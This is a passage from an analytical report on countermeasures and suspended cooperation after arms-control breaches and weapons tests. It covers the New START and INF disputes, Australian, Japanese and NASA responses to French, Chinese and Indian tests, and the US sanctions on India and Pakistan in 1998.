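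Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. In the air services dispute, the arbitrators considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, made only a rough comparison, and accepted an American measure somewhat harsher than the French one. In 1997, by contrast, the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately by diverting the Danube after Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project.

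If several lawful measures would be effective, the injured state should choose one that lets it resume performance later. It must first call on the other state to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights. It must suspend the countermeasures if the breach has stopped and a court or tribunal that can bind both sides is hearing the dispute. It must end them once the other state has complied.

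Some measures are forbidden whatever the other side has done. Countermeasures may not involve force, so a state couldn't justify bombing a test site as a countermeasure. They may not infringe fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, or peremptory norms, the few rules that states can never set aside. They also may not override a dispute settlement procedure that applies between the two states, or the inviolability of diplomats and their premises. A treaty can also exclude countermeasures or, as in the World Trade Organization, require prior authorisation.

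The Commission left open whether states that are not directly injured may take countermeasures when the violator breached a duty owed to a group of states that includes them, or to all states. Under Article 54, the rules do not affect such a state's right to take "lawful measures", but the article does not specify whether these include countermeasures. In 2001 the Commission called the practice embryonic and controversial. The question became more pressing in 2022, when Western governments froze Russian central bank reserves because of the war in Ukraine.

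For arms control treaties, the gap may be smaller than it looks. Under the Commission's articles, all the other parties count as injured if a breach radically changes the position of every one of them, which is also the condition in the last row of the table. If a treaty meets this condition, each party can claim to be directly injured. Retorsion would be legally safer for states outside the treaty, or for those responding to the breach of a mere moratorium.

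### The New START dispute

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. They also had to exchange data twice a year, notify each other of changes to their forces, and meet at least twice a year in a Bilateral Consultative Commission. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications by February 2023.

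Both sides agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States ended its pause in June 2022 and announced an inspection that August. Russia responded by exempting all its facilities from inspection, citing a clause on temporary exemptions. It complained that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. In November it called off a meeting of the consultative commission four days before it was due to start.

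In January 2023 the US State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and by failing to hold the postponed meeting within 45 days. The department argued that the exemption clause was for specific difficulties at specific sites, and that Russia had named none. A spokesperson said that Russia needed only to admit inspectors and attend a meeting. Russia rejected the finding. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, the Russian foreign ministry said that any concession would be "unjustified, untimely, and inappropriate" until Washington changed its hostile policy.

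President Putin announced the suspension on 21 February. Russia formally notified the United States on 28 February and stopped sending treaty notifications the same day. Its foreign ministry said that the United States had exceeded the treaty's numerical limits and was in material breach. It also claimed a fundamental change of circumstances, arguing that the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" and so undermining the principles in the treaty's preamble. Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits until the treaty expired, and to keep announcing launches of long-range missiles.

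On 14 March the United States told Russia in a diplomatic note that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia still had to meet all its obligations. The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) argued that the United States had complied with the treaty, so Russia had no breach to invoke, and that Western support for Ukraine did not excuse Russia from its duties. *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* (Bugos 2023) also notes that the treaty contained no provision for suspension. That omission doesn't by itself make suspension unlawful, because Article 60 gives states a right to suspend after a material breach even if the treaty is silent.

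### How strong was Russia's case?

Russia's best argument concerned the numerical limits. The United States had converted 56 launchers on Trident submarines and 41 B-52H bombers to non-nuclear roles, and no longer counted them. Russia said it could not confirm the conversions. In March 2023 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the limit, so if the 97 converted items still counted, the true total was 897. An excess of 97 would probably have been a material breach.

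The United States replied that the converted items could not employ nuclear weapons, that it had shown them to Russia as the treaty required, and that Russia could inspect them. It had also negotiated voluntary measures to address Russia's concerns about the submarine launchers, which suggests that those concerns were not simply a pretext. No court or tribunal ruled on the charge.

Even if Russia's charge about the conversions was correct, Russia may have lost the right to rely on it. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state can no longer invoke a breach if it expressly agreed, knowing the facts, that the treaty continues in operation. Russia had complained about the conversions for years before it agreed in 2021 to extend New START to February 2026. It could answer that it had never accepted the conversions and had extended the treaty hoping to settle the dispute. But Russia cancelled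 the November 2022 meeting, although the State Department says that every topic Russia had raised was on the agenda.

The argument from changed circumstances is weaker. Article 62 requires that the circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, that nobody foresaw the change, and that the change radically transforms the remaining duties. Counting and inspecting missiles was much the same task in 2023 as in 2010, and Russia undermined its own argument by promising to keep the limits. A state also can't invoke a change that results from its own breach of an obligation owed to another party. Western hostility had grown mainly because of the invasion of Ukraine, which most governments regard as a violation of the UN Charter.

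Denying Russia its inspection rights would have been a serious violation. But the State Department said that Russian inspectors had visas and usable air routes, and that Russia had not announced an inspection since February 2020. Russia also objected to admitting Americans to bases that Ukraine had tried to strike, allegedly with American help. That objection is easier to sympathise with, and it might have justified exempting those bases for a time, but hardly every facility in the country.

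Russia also ignored the procedure in Article 65 by stopping its notifications on the day it gave formal notice. It rejected a US proposal for an emergency meeting of the consultative commission in March. Special urgency might excuse the lack of a waiting period, but it doesn't explain the refusal to meet.

The American view that the suspension was invalid seems right, although that depends partly on technical facts about the conversions that outsiders can't check. Russia had a clearer legal option in withdrawal, which the treaty allowed either party to do on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. But withdrawal would also have freed the United States from the limits.

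### The four American countermeasures

The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four steps:

| American step | Effective from | Related Russian conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the twice-yearly data update | 30 March 2023 | Russia refused to provide its own update |
| Withholding notifications, such as changes in the status or location of missiles | 1 June 2023 | Russia stopped its notifications on 28 February |
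| Blocking inspections by revoking visas and aircraft clearances | 1 June 2023 | Russia had refused American inspections since August 2022 |
| Withholding telemetry, the technical data that missiles transmit in test flights | 1 June 2023 | Russia refused to meet to agree on an exchange |

The United States continued to observe the central limits and to announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement and major strategic exercises under a 1989 agreement. In May 2023 it published its total numbers of warheads, missiles and launchers, a small part of the data it had withheld from Russia in March.

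The usual danger of misjudging the other side's breach was small for the United States in this case. If Russia's suspension was invalid, its refusal to perform was a continuing breach to which the United States could respond. If the suspension was valid, it released both parties, so the United States no longer owed Russia the data or notifications.

The data and notification measures are easily proportionate, since the United States withheld what Russia was withholding. It also waited three months before stopping its notifications, although Russia had stopped all of its own at once. Blocking inspections deprived Russia of little, because it had not sent inspectors for more than three years. Revoking the visas of inspectors who were outside the country did not violate diplomatic inviolability.

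Most of the measures were easy to reverse. The United States could issue new visas and resume its data updates. It could not make up for the notifications it had withheld, but the Commission requires reversibility only as far as possible. It is also hard to call withholding notifications from a state that sends none excessive. The United States gave Russia advance notice, said that it would reverse the measures if Russia complied, and repeatedly offered to meet.

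Officials were less consistent about the purpose of the measures. The State Department said they were meant to bring Russia back into compliance, but Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in June 2023 that they would ensure Russia did not "receive benefits from a treaty they refuse to abide by". This could be read as simple reciprocity, which is not by itself a permitted purpose. A tribunal would probably have accepted the measures anyway, given the explicit offer to reverse them, but the Mexican case shows why officials should be careful about how they justify such steps.

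Withholding telemetry, unlike the other measures, did not suspend a treaty duty. New START required an exchange only for a number of launches that both parties agreed on each year, and Russia would not meet to agree on one. The State Department said that the treaty did not require the United States to hand over the information unilaterally. Withholding it was therefore retorsion, although the department called it a countermeasure.

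The measures did not bring Russia back into compliance. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found that Russia had refused inspections, meetings, data and notifications throughout 2024. Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads in September 2022, one below the limit. The department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year.

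### Expiry in February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, with Russia's suspension and the American countermeasures still in place. The parties had already used the only extension the treaty allowed. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments reached no formal agreement before the treaty expired. President Trump called instead for a new, modernised treaty. Later in February Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

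Such a statement is a political promise, like a testing moratorium. Since New START expired, neither country has owed the other data or inspections under it, so neither needs a legal excuse for withholding them. Responsibility for earlier breaches does not automatically end when a treaty does, but Russia can no longer meet the American condition that it return to full compliance. The agreements on launch and exercise notices are separate treaties and did not depend on New START.

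### The INF suspensions of 2019

In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty over its new cruise missile and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. In February 2019 the United States suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Putin responded in March with a decree suspending Russia's obligations "until the U.S. ends its violations of the treaty or until it terminates", as Isachenkov (2019) reported in *Putin suspends Russian obligations under INF nuclear pact*. Russia denied any breach and said that American missile defence sites in eastern Europe could launch forbidden cruise missiles, which the United States denied.

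Russia could in theory have saved the treaty by complying within the six months. But the Trump administration also saw the treaty as an obstacle to matching China's intermediate-range missiles, according to Isachenkov, and Russian compliance would not have removed that obstacle. This motive did not make the American suspension unlawful under Article 60, because the only test under that article is whether there was a material breach. If the United States had relied on countermeasures, it would have had to show that it was trying to restore compliance.

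The 2019 suspensions of the INF Treaty covered its central ban, so they freed the United States and Russia to develop the forbidden missiles before the US withdrawal took effect. In 2023, by contrast, both governments stopped verification under New START but said they would keep to its limits on weapons, and neither gave notice of withdrawal.

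## Choosing what to suspend: France, China and India

The United States and Russia could respond to each other by suspending parts of the treaty in dispute. Governments that objected to the French and Chinese nuclear tests in 1995, or to India shooting down one of its own satellites in 2019, had no such option because no treaty in force banned those tests. They had to choose which of their other dealings with the country to stop. Australia stopped mainly military contacts, Japan stopped a small part of its aid, and NASA stopped a single working group. These were largely acts of retorsion, which needed no proof of a breach.

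### Australia and the South Pacific Forum against France

On 13 June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would end the testing moratorium it had observed since 1992. It would conduct eight underground tests in French Polynesia between September 1995 and May 1996, then sign the test ban treaty that governments were still negotiating, according to Australian prime minister Paul Keating's *Parliamentary Motion on French Nuclear Testing* (1995). Keating froze defence cooperation with France on 14 June.

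The Australian government did not want a rupture with France. It sought a response that was "credible but proportionate", according to cabinet papers described in The Strategist's *The National Archives releases (part 3)* (2018), and officials advised that the tests should not dominate the relationship. The public wanted a stronger response. When a reporter asked Gareth Evans, the foreign minister, whether he meant that the French decision was not as bad as it could have been, he replied "Exactly" and explained that the series of tests was limited and would end with France joining a test ban. Nossal and Vivian (1997) write in *A Brief Madness*, their study of the Australian protests, that the press reported only the first word of his answer.

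Evans then led a delegation to Paris from the South Pacific Forum, the regional organisation of Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific island states. France refused to change its plans, and on 23 June the Australian government announced a longer list of measures. Keating described its policy as responding "in a measured, graduated way" that left France every chance to address the region's concerns. The defence measures were as follows:

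- Australia suspended visits by its ships and military aircraft to France and the French Pacific territories, and barred French ones from Australia. It cancelled a frigate's visit to New Caledonia and two by patrol boats.
- It suspended exchanges of students between staff colleges, language training in New Caledonia, and an army course's visit to French companies.
- Officers and defence officials of one-star rank or above stopped visiting each other's countries.
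- French companies could bid as prime contractors for major defence equipment only if the defence minister approved each bid.
- Australia stopped work on four proposed agreements, among them one on naval equipment and one on exchanging classified maritime information.

The government also recalled its ambassador for consultations. Almost all the defence measures were to last only as long as France kept testing, so France knew what would end them.

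Ships and aircraft could still visit for humanitarian work or disaster relief. Australia had also been using New Caledonia for patrol flights. It promised to keep up the same level of maritime surveillance for the Pacific island countries without those visits, accepting some inconvenience so that third countries would not lose a service because of the dispute.

Keating ruled out trade restrictions. Two-way trade with France was worth A$1.8 billion, about 2% of Australia's total, and Nossal and Vivian report that more than half of Australia's exports to France were wool and coal. The Independent's *French nuclear test row grows* reported that Australia was suspending uranium sales, but Keating had said only that Australia would keep its existing policy of signing no new contracts until France joined a comprehensive test ban. Deliveries under old contracts could continue. Cameron (1996), in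 *Uranium sales to France increased*, an article in a left-wing weekly, quotes a Greens senator's claim that Australia had supplied France with 400 tonnes a year during this supposed ban. The government ended the policy in October 1996, a month after France signed the test ban treaty.

In a Newspoll survey taken just after the June announcement, more than 60% of Australians still thought the response too weak, according to Green Left's *ALP left crumbles on French tests* (1995). Pressure for further steps continued, and on 1 August the defence minister, Robert Ray, barred the French company Dassault from bidding for a A$740 million contract to supply training jets. In June the cabinet had authorised him to exclude a French bidder from one project whenever he chose, but Nossal and Vivian write that he apparently did not tell Keating before he acted. Ray admitted Dassault's aircraft was not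 a favourite to win. France recalled its ambassador and withdrew its state electricity company from bidding for a privatisation in Victoria.

Excluding Dassault fitted poorly with the rest of the policy. Port visits could resume as soon as France stopped testing, but Australia could hardly take back the contract once it had awarded it to another firm. The exclusion provoked retaliation but probably cost Dassault little.

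The government had even less control over what private citizens did. Unions cut off mail and telephone services to French diplomatic missions and for a time held a French diplomatic bag. Karin von Strokirch, whom Nossal and Vivian cite, argued that Australia breached its obligations towards diplomatic missions by refusing to override the bans. An arsonist attacked the premises of the French honorary consul in Perth. Consumers boycotted French goods, and sales of French champagne fell by 20%. These boycotts may well have cost France more than the official measures did, but the government could not promise to end them if France complied.

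### The Forum's own suspension

In June, Keating proposed, among other measures, suspending France as a dialogue partner of the South Pacific Forum for as long as it tested. Dialogue partners are outside governments that meet the Forum's members after their annual summit. The Forum did not act on the proposal at once. After the first French test, on 5 September, the Forum's secretary-general still planned to use the dialogue on 17 and 18 September to press France and China to stop testing, according to a statement circulated at the United Nations.

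The Forum suspended France around the time of the second test, on 1 October. The suspension lasted 11 months, according to Pacific Islands Monthly's *Welcome back, France* (1996), but the Forum did not cut off all contact. On 6 and 7 October, France sat with Forum members in Western Samoa at a meeting of the parties to the regional environment convention (SPREP 1995). Australia made a statement about the tests, and New Zealand submitted comments on whether France was complying with the convention. France had lost a seat that gave it some standing in the region, but it still had to attend a meeting where its neighbours could question it about the tests.

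*Testing of a Nuclear Weapon by France* (Keating, 1995) reports that, besides an end to testing, the Forum's leaders called on France to close the test facilities, accept full responsibility for any harm and open its data and sites to outside scientists. When France announced the end of its programme after a sixth test on 27 January 1996, Keating repeated the demands for closure and access in *Conclusion of the French Nuclear Testing Program* (1996). He did not mention the defence measures, which by their own terms should have ended with the testing.

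The Forum's leaders readmitted France at their meeting in the Marshall Islands in early September 1996, as Anastasiou (1996) reported for New Zealand television. This was seven months after the last test, although Keating had originally proposed suspending France only while it was testing. The delay may have occurred only because the leaders met once a year.

### Japan against China

China tested a nuclear weapon on 17 August 1995. Japan was then China's largest aid donor. Under its 1992 aid charter, the Japanese government was supposed to consider whether a recipient was developing weapons of mass destruction. On 29 August it froze its grants to China, worth about 7 billion yen (roughly $57 million) a year. The Japan Times called the freeze a "mainly symbolic protest".

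The grants were small compared with Japan's low-interest loans to China. According to JICA (1997), the Japanese aid agency, Japan had committed 810 billion yen in loans for the fiscal years 1990 to 1995, or about 135 billion a year, nearly 20 times the frozen grants. The proportions were similar over the whole programme. *Forty-Two Years of Japanese ODA to China Comes to an End* puts grants at 157.6 billion yen out of total aid of 3.66 trillion.

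Wakisaka's *Japanese Development Cooperation for China* explains why the government chose to suspend grants. Politicians in several parties were angry, and the largest opposition party wanted to halt all aid, including loans. But Japan had promised the loans for several years ahead, and to stop them the foreign ministry would have had to persuade three other ministries. It made decisions on grants one year at a time. Freezing the grants was a compromise between politicians and officials, and Yohei Kono, the foreign minister, announced the same evening that Japan would honour its loan commitment.

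In practice the loans stalled too. Japan had agreed in December 1994 to lend China another 580 billion yen for 1996 to 1998, but from the summer of 1995 it put off sending the experts who were to prepare the new lending. Wakisaka considers the loans "in all practicality frozen", though the foreign ministry did not admit it. The governing Liberal Democratic Party allowed the experts to travel in November 1996, almost four months after China's last test.

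Japan delayed its loans to China but did not reduce them. On 4 September 1997 the two governments signed for 202.9 billion yen of the loans, according to The Japan Times' *Hashimoto arrives in China with 200 billion yen in hand* (1997). By the end of 1998 Japan had committed the full 580 billion yen, according to JICA (1998), for 51 projects instead of the 40 first planned.

The fall in Japanese aid to China in 1996 makes the freeze look more severe than it was. Aid fell by 37.6%, to $861.4 million, and The Japan Times linked the fall to the grant freeze. But Wakisaka's figures show that grants had come to only $83.1 million in 1995, while total aid fell by about $519 million, so stopping every grant would explain less than a sixth of the fall. The rest must have come from loans and technical cooperation. The stalled talks may have contributed, but Japan paid out loans over years as construction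 advanced, and a weaker yen also reduced the dollar value of each payment.

An undeclared suspension appeals to a divided government because officials can satisfy angry politicians without openly breaking a promise. But it is a poor way to change the target's conduct. Japan insisted that its loans to China had not stopped, so it could hardly tell China what to do to restart them.

Even the condition for resuming the grants was mostly implied. Japan had complained that China refused to join the testing moratorium, so China might reasonably have expected the grants to resume once it did. On 29 July 1996 China carried out its forty-fifth test and announced that it would stop testing. But by then the two countries were also quarrelling over Taiwan and the Senkaku Islands, which both claim, and conservatives in Japan's governing party resisted any resumption. Japan told China in February 1997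 that the grants would resume, and the cabinet formally approved this in late March. The first new grant was 1.7 billion yen for medical equipment in Nanjing. The freeze had lasted 19 months, including eight after China stopped testing.

Japan had done more in 1989. After the Chinese government violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests that June, Japan froze the loans themselves until November 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan to Extend $975-Million Loan* (1991). It acted then with the other large industrial democracies. Wakisaka writes that China's nuclear tests caused little concern in the West, which left Japan to act largely alone.

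### NASA against India's space agency

On 27 March 2019 India destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile. Two days later NASA suspended its human spaceflight working group with the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO). According to SpaceNews, a NASA official wrote to ISRO's chairman that the suspension would last until ISRO gave assurances that India would not conduct further tests that could affect human spaceflight in low Earth orbit. He added that other cooperation would continue.

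On paper this was the best designed of the three responses. The test had scattered debris, some of it into orbits that rose above the International Space Station, and NASA estimated that the danger to the station from small debris would increase by 44% over ten days. Cooperation on human spaceflight was therefore a natural choice for suspension. The condition covered only tests that could endanger people in orbit, so India could accept it without giving up anti-satellite weapons altogether.

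But the White House did not back the suspension. On 2 April NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, told a committee of the House of Representatives that the agency had not changed any of its cooperative agreements with India because of the test, although the suspension was then in force. On 4 April he wrote to ISRO that the working group would continue, citing "guidance received from the White House". Three other groups, on planetary science, earth science and the physics of the sun, would also continue, according to Business Standard's *Cooperation with ISRO remains intact*.

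SpaceNews reported no assurance from India, and the news about the debris had worsened. On 1 April Bridenstine had cited 24 pieces in orbits reaching above the space station, and by 5 April the US military listed at least 45. The change of course had more to do with diplomacy. Brookings' *India's anti-satellite test presents a window of opportunity for the Trump administration* notes that the administration viewed India as a critical strategic partner.

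The suspension may have had no practical effect. The working group was thought to be discussing possible American help for India's plan to launch astronauts, and SpaceNews could not establish that its six-day suspension mattered. The largest joint project, a radar satellite on which NASA expected to spend nearly $900 million, appeared in neither letter. With so little at stake, NASA could have waited to ask the White House first. Instead it set a condition and dropped it within a week, which gave India reason to take the next such demand less seriously.

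### How the three responses compare

| | France, 1995–96 | China, 1995–97 | India, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Announcement of eight nuclear tests, 13 June 1995 | Nuclear test, 17 August 1995 | Anti-satellite test, 27 March 2019 |
| Steps | Australia: defence freeze (14 June), wider defence limits and ambassador's recall (23 June), exclusion of Dassault (1 August). Forum: suspension as dialogue partner (about October) | Japan: freeze on grants (29 August) and an undeclared delay to loans | NASA: suspension of one working group (29 March) |
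| What was spared | Trade, existing uranium contracts, disaster relief | Officially, the yen loans | All other joint projects |
| Restoration condition | An end to testing | Implied: an end to testing | Assurances about future tests |
| Length | Defence limits: about seven months, if they ended with the tests. Forum: 11 months | Grants: 19 months. Loans: about 15 months | Six days |
| Outcome | Six tests instead of eight; France then signed the test ban | Testing continued until 29 July 1996, then a moratorium | Work resumed with no reported assurance from India |

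Australia, Japan and NASA all protected the cooperation they valued most. Australia kept its trade, Japan publicly stood by the loans that also benefited its exporters, and NASA kept its expensive satellite. This made the measures easier to sustain, but it also let each target see how little the other side was prepared to give up.

How much a government suspended also depended on who had carried out the test. Keating said in September 1995 that Australia had taken the widest diplomatic measures it had ever taken against another democracy, according to PM Transcripts (1995), an official archive. China was testing in the same months. The Forum called on it to stop and considered a United Nations resolution, as a statement of 22 August in PM Transcripts records, but Australia announced no comparable suspension of cooperation with China. Nossal and Vivian conclude that Australian anger had more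 to do with the country doing the testing than with the tests, partly because being angry with France had few consequences for Australians. Keating's explanation was that France was testing in other people's region and could have tested at home if the tests were as safe as it claimed. That distinction is fair, but it concerns where France tested, and a government that wants to defend a general norm against testing needs to respond to both countries.

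Strategic interests also affected when cooperation resumed. India did not have to meet NASA's condition because the White House wanted good relations with it. Australia suspended defence ties with Pakistan over the 1998 nuclear tests and later restored them to show support for Pakistan's stand against terrorism, according to Zee News' *Australia resumes defence ties with Pakistan*. In 2026, when China tested a ballistic missile into the Pacific, the Forum's ministers asked officials to draft a statement for their leaders, the Pacific Islands News Association reported (PINA, 2026).

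### Did the suspensions end the testing?

France and China stopped testing in 1996, as the governments that suspended cooperation had asked, but both had planned to stop anyway. Chirac announced the resumption and the end of French testing in the same speech, before Australia had suspended any cooperation. China had said it would test until negotiators agreed on the test ban treaty, and it stopped about two months before the treaty opened for signature.

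Suspending cooperation more plausibly contributed to France's decision to drop two tests. On the eve of the first test, after nearly three months of protest, Chirac first suggested that six might be enough. He said France would stop when its scientists had the information they needed, which could have been a face-saving way to yield to pressure. But cancelled staff visits were a minor part of that pressure, which also included riots in Tahiti, consumer boycotts and criticism from the European Parliament. France's allies were also divided. According to Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament, the prime minister said that a strictly limited series should not affect the prospects for a test ban.

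France made another concession, possibly in part because of regional pressure. In June the Australian parliament had considered a motion calling on France to sign the protocols of the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty. Before its third test, France announced that it would sign them, as Keating noted in *The Third French Nuclear Test* (1995). But France gave up little by promising not to test in the Pacific, because it was about to close its test site there.

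On China, Wakisaka reports that some observers credited Japan's aid charter, but considers it hard to separate the effect of the freeze from the wider pressure of the treaty negotiations. Japanese officials had not tried to start a dialogue with China about its tests. Comparing France and China also counts against suspension having had a large effect. Australia suspended a good deal of cooperation with France but none with China, and Japan froze only a small part of its aid to China. Yet France and China finished testing within six months of each other, as the treaty neared completion. Two cases can't settle the matter, but the treaty is the simpler explanation. Keating's June list had also included sending officials to the nuclear-armed states to argue for a strong and early test ban. If the treaty stopped the testing, that mission was probably a better use of Australian effort than cancelling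 port visits.

The Australian condition was clear, but it was also a weak deterrent. A suspension that ends with the last test does not penalize the violator afterwards, unlike the suspensions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. France knew in June 1995 that it would finish testing by the following May, so it could expect to lose less than a year of military contacts with Australia. Japan's freeze outlasted the Chinese tests, but only because of later disputes that China could not have taken into account when it decided to test.

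Australia could have threatened to keep its limits in place for two more years. That would have made the penalty heavier, but it would also have meant shunning France after it had stopped testing and signed the treaty that Australia wanted. The government chose to make it easy for relations to recover, which was sensible because France had already promised to stop testing. It would have been a worse choice against a state that intended to keep testing indefinitely.

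The suspensions helped governments at home. Australian ministers could respond to public anger without restricting trade, and Japanese officials could offer parliament a partial halt to aid instead of a complete one. Both governments may also have hoped to warn other countries that testing would have consequences. If so, they did not deter India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

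## Suspension required by statute: the 1998 nuclear tests

When India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, a 1994 statute listed the forms of cooperation that President Clinton had to stop, and he could not exempt any of them on his own authority. Australia, Japan and NASA, by contrast, decided what to suspend only after the events they were responding to. Setting the penalty by law makes it more certain, which should make it a better deterrent, but it also leaves the president with little to offer a country that is willing to change course.

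### The Symington, Pressler and Glenn amendments

Congress wrote three provisions that affected India or Pakistan, each named after a senator. The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off economic and military aid to countries without recognised nuclear weapons that acquired uranium enrichment equipment outside international safeguards. According to *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 1999), the United States applied it to Pakistan in April 1979, after finding evidence of a secret enrichment plant. Congress later allowed waivers, and aid resumed while the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

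The Pressler Amendment of 1985 applied to Pakistan alone. It allowed aid and government arms sales to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents did so until October 1989. In October 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify this, and the aid stopped.

The Glenn Amendment dates from 1977, but the version in force in 1998 came from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994. It applied to any "non-nuclear-weapon state" that received or detonated a nuclear explosive device. The term covered every country that had not exploded one before 1 January 1967, so India and Pakistan counted as non-nuclear-weapon states even after they had tested. China and France had exploded devices before that date, so the law did not apply to their 1995 tests. The statute defined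 a nuclear explosive device as one designed to release more nuclear energy than a pound of TNT would, a threshold that the test ban treaty does not have.

Congress left out a waiver with President Reagan in mind. Leonard Weiss, who had been Senator Glenn's senior aide on the subject, explained that the Reagan administration was so eager in 1981 to fight the Soviet Union through Afghan guerrillas that Congress doubted it would punish a Pakistani test. *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere, 1999), which quotes Weiss, makes the general case for automatic sanctions, but Congress had not acted on any general theory of deterrence.

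### Seven sanctions and no way to end them

Once the president determined that a country had set off a device, he had to stop the following "forthwith":

- Foreign aid, except humanitarian assistance and food.
- Arms sales and licences for arms exports.
- Military financing.
- Credits, guarantees and other financial assistance from US government agencies.
- American support for loans from international institutions such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).
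- Loans by American banks to the country's government, except for buying food.
- Exports of certain goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

The president could delay the sanctions for up to 30 days of continuous session of Congress if he certified that imposing them at once would harm national security. The delay also provided the statute's only route to a waiver. If a member of Congress introduced a joint resolution to authorise one during that period, the Senate had to consider it under fast-track rules. Morrow and Carriere slightly overstate the restriction when they write that the law allowed no waivers of any sort, though the president could not grant one alone.

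The statute contained no provision for ending the sanctions, and for aid and arms sales it used the word "terminate". The offence was detonating a device while a non-nuclear-weapon state, and nothing the country did later could change that, so the law set no condition for restoration. Congress did set an end point in another section of the same act, which Grimmett compares with this one. That section punishes people who finance proliferation, and its sanctions last 12 months, after which they lapse if the president makes certain determinations.

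### From the tests to the waivers

India announced three underground tests on 11 May and two more on 13 May. Clinton imposed the sanctions on 13 May without using the 30-day delay, and so apparently gave up the fast-track route to a waiver. He also sent a team under Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, to persuade Pakistan not to test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, many observers expected the United States to offer to settle a dispute over F-16 fighters it had withheld since 1990. Delaying the sanctions on India might have given Clinton more room later, but it would have looked lenient while Pakistan was deciding whether to test. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May, and Clinton imposed the same sanctions on it.

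No president had applied the law before, and officials took until 18 June to announce the details. On that day the State Department also published what it wanted from India and Pakistan. It wanted them to halt testing, sign the test ban treaty immediately and without conditions, refrain from deploying or testing missiles and nuclear weapons, and stop producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that weapons need. It also wanted them to cooperate in negotiations on a treaty banning its production, formalise their controls on sensitive exports, and reduce the tensions between them, including over Kashmir.

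These demands came closest to a condition for restoring cooperation, but the State Department could not promise that meeting them would end the sanctions. Even if India had met every demand the day after the announcement, Congress would still have had to pass a law before the president could lift the sanctions. The list was also very long, and some demands were harder to meet than others. India could halt its tests simply by not conducting another, but it had been fighting and arguing with Pakistan over Kashmir for 50 years.

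The tests violated no treaty ban, since neither India nor Pakistan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or signed the test ban treaty. Most of the sanctions were therefore retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts), and American agencies took care not to break contracts. The Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods, stopped new business but went ahead with transactions it had already approved.

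The law required the United States to oppose international loans to India and Pakistan, but the country could not block them alone because it held less than 18% of the votes in the lending institutions. On 12 June the G8 (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada and Russia) agreed to postpone loans to the two countries, except those for basic human needs such as schools, clinics and clean water. The G8 members other than Russia had only about 45% of the votes in the IMF and the World Bank, so the coalition needed support from others, such as the Nordic countries. It did not have to win formal votes, because the managers of these institutions don't submit a loan to the board if they find that a majority opposes it.

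Congress began to loosen the sanctions in July. The 1994 law exempted food from several sanctions but not from the ban on government credits, and American farmers needed those credits to sell wheat to Pakistan. The Senate voted 98 to 0 on 9 July to exempt agricultural credits. The exemption became law on 14 July, one day before Pakistan closed a tender for 365,000 tonnes of wheat. On 15 July the Senate adopted an amendment by Sam Brownback that would let the president waive other sanctions.

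Officials meanwhile interpreted the rest of the law leniently. In July they said the United States would not oppose negotiations on IMF loans to Pakistan and would abstain when the board voted. They considered abstention enough to meet the law's requirement to oppose such loans. According to Morrow and Carriere, the Treasury eventually interpreted the ban on bank lending as exempting American banks.

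The Brownback Amendment became law on 21 October. It allowed the president to waive the sanctions on aid, government credits, international loans and bank lending for up to a year, but not those on arms sales, military financing or sensitive exports. In early November Clinton announced that he would use this authority, citing Indian and Pakistani commitments about further testing, and he signed the formal waiver on 1 December. The waiver on international loans covered only Pakistan, and the administration continued to oppose World Bank loans to India until February 1999.

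In October 1999 a new law removed the time limit and let the president waive the military sanctions too. Clinton used it mainly for India. Pakistan received less relief because its army had overthrown the elected government on 12 October, which triggered a separate law barring aid after coups. President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries on 22 September 2001, after the September 11 attacks, when the United States again wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

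By then India and Pakistan had met little of the June 1998 list. Neither had signed the test ban treaty. Both tested ballistic missiles in April 1999 and fought each other in the Kargil district of Kashmir that summer. Both did stop testing nuclear weapons and have not resumed. But some experts told the Congressional Research Service at the time that India's five tests may have given it enough data, although many others doubted it. Morrow and Carriere decline to judge how the sanctions affected policy, because the United States eased them too soon for a fair test.

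### What India lost

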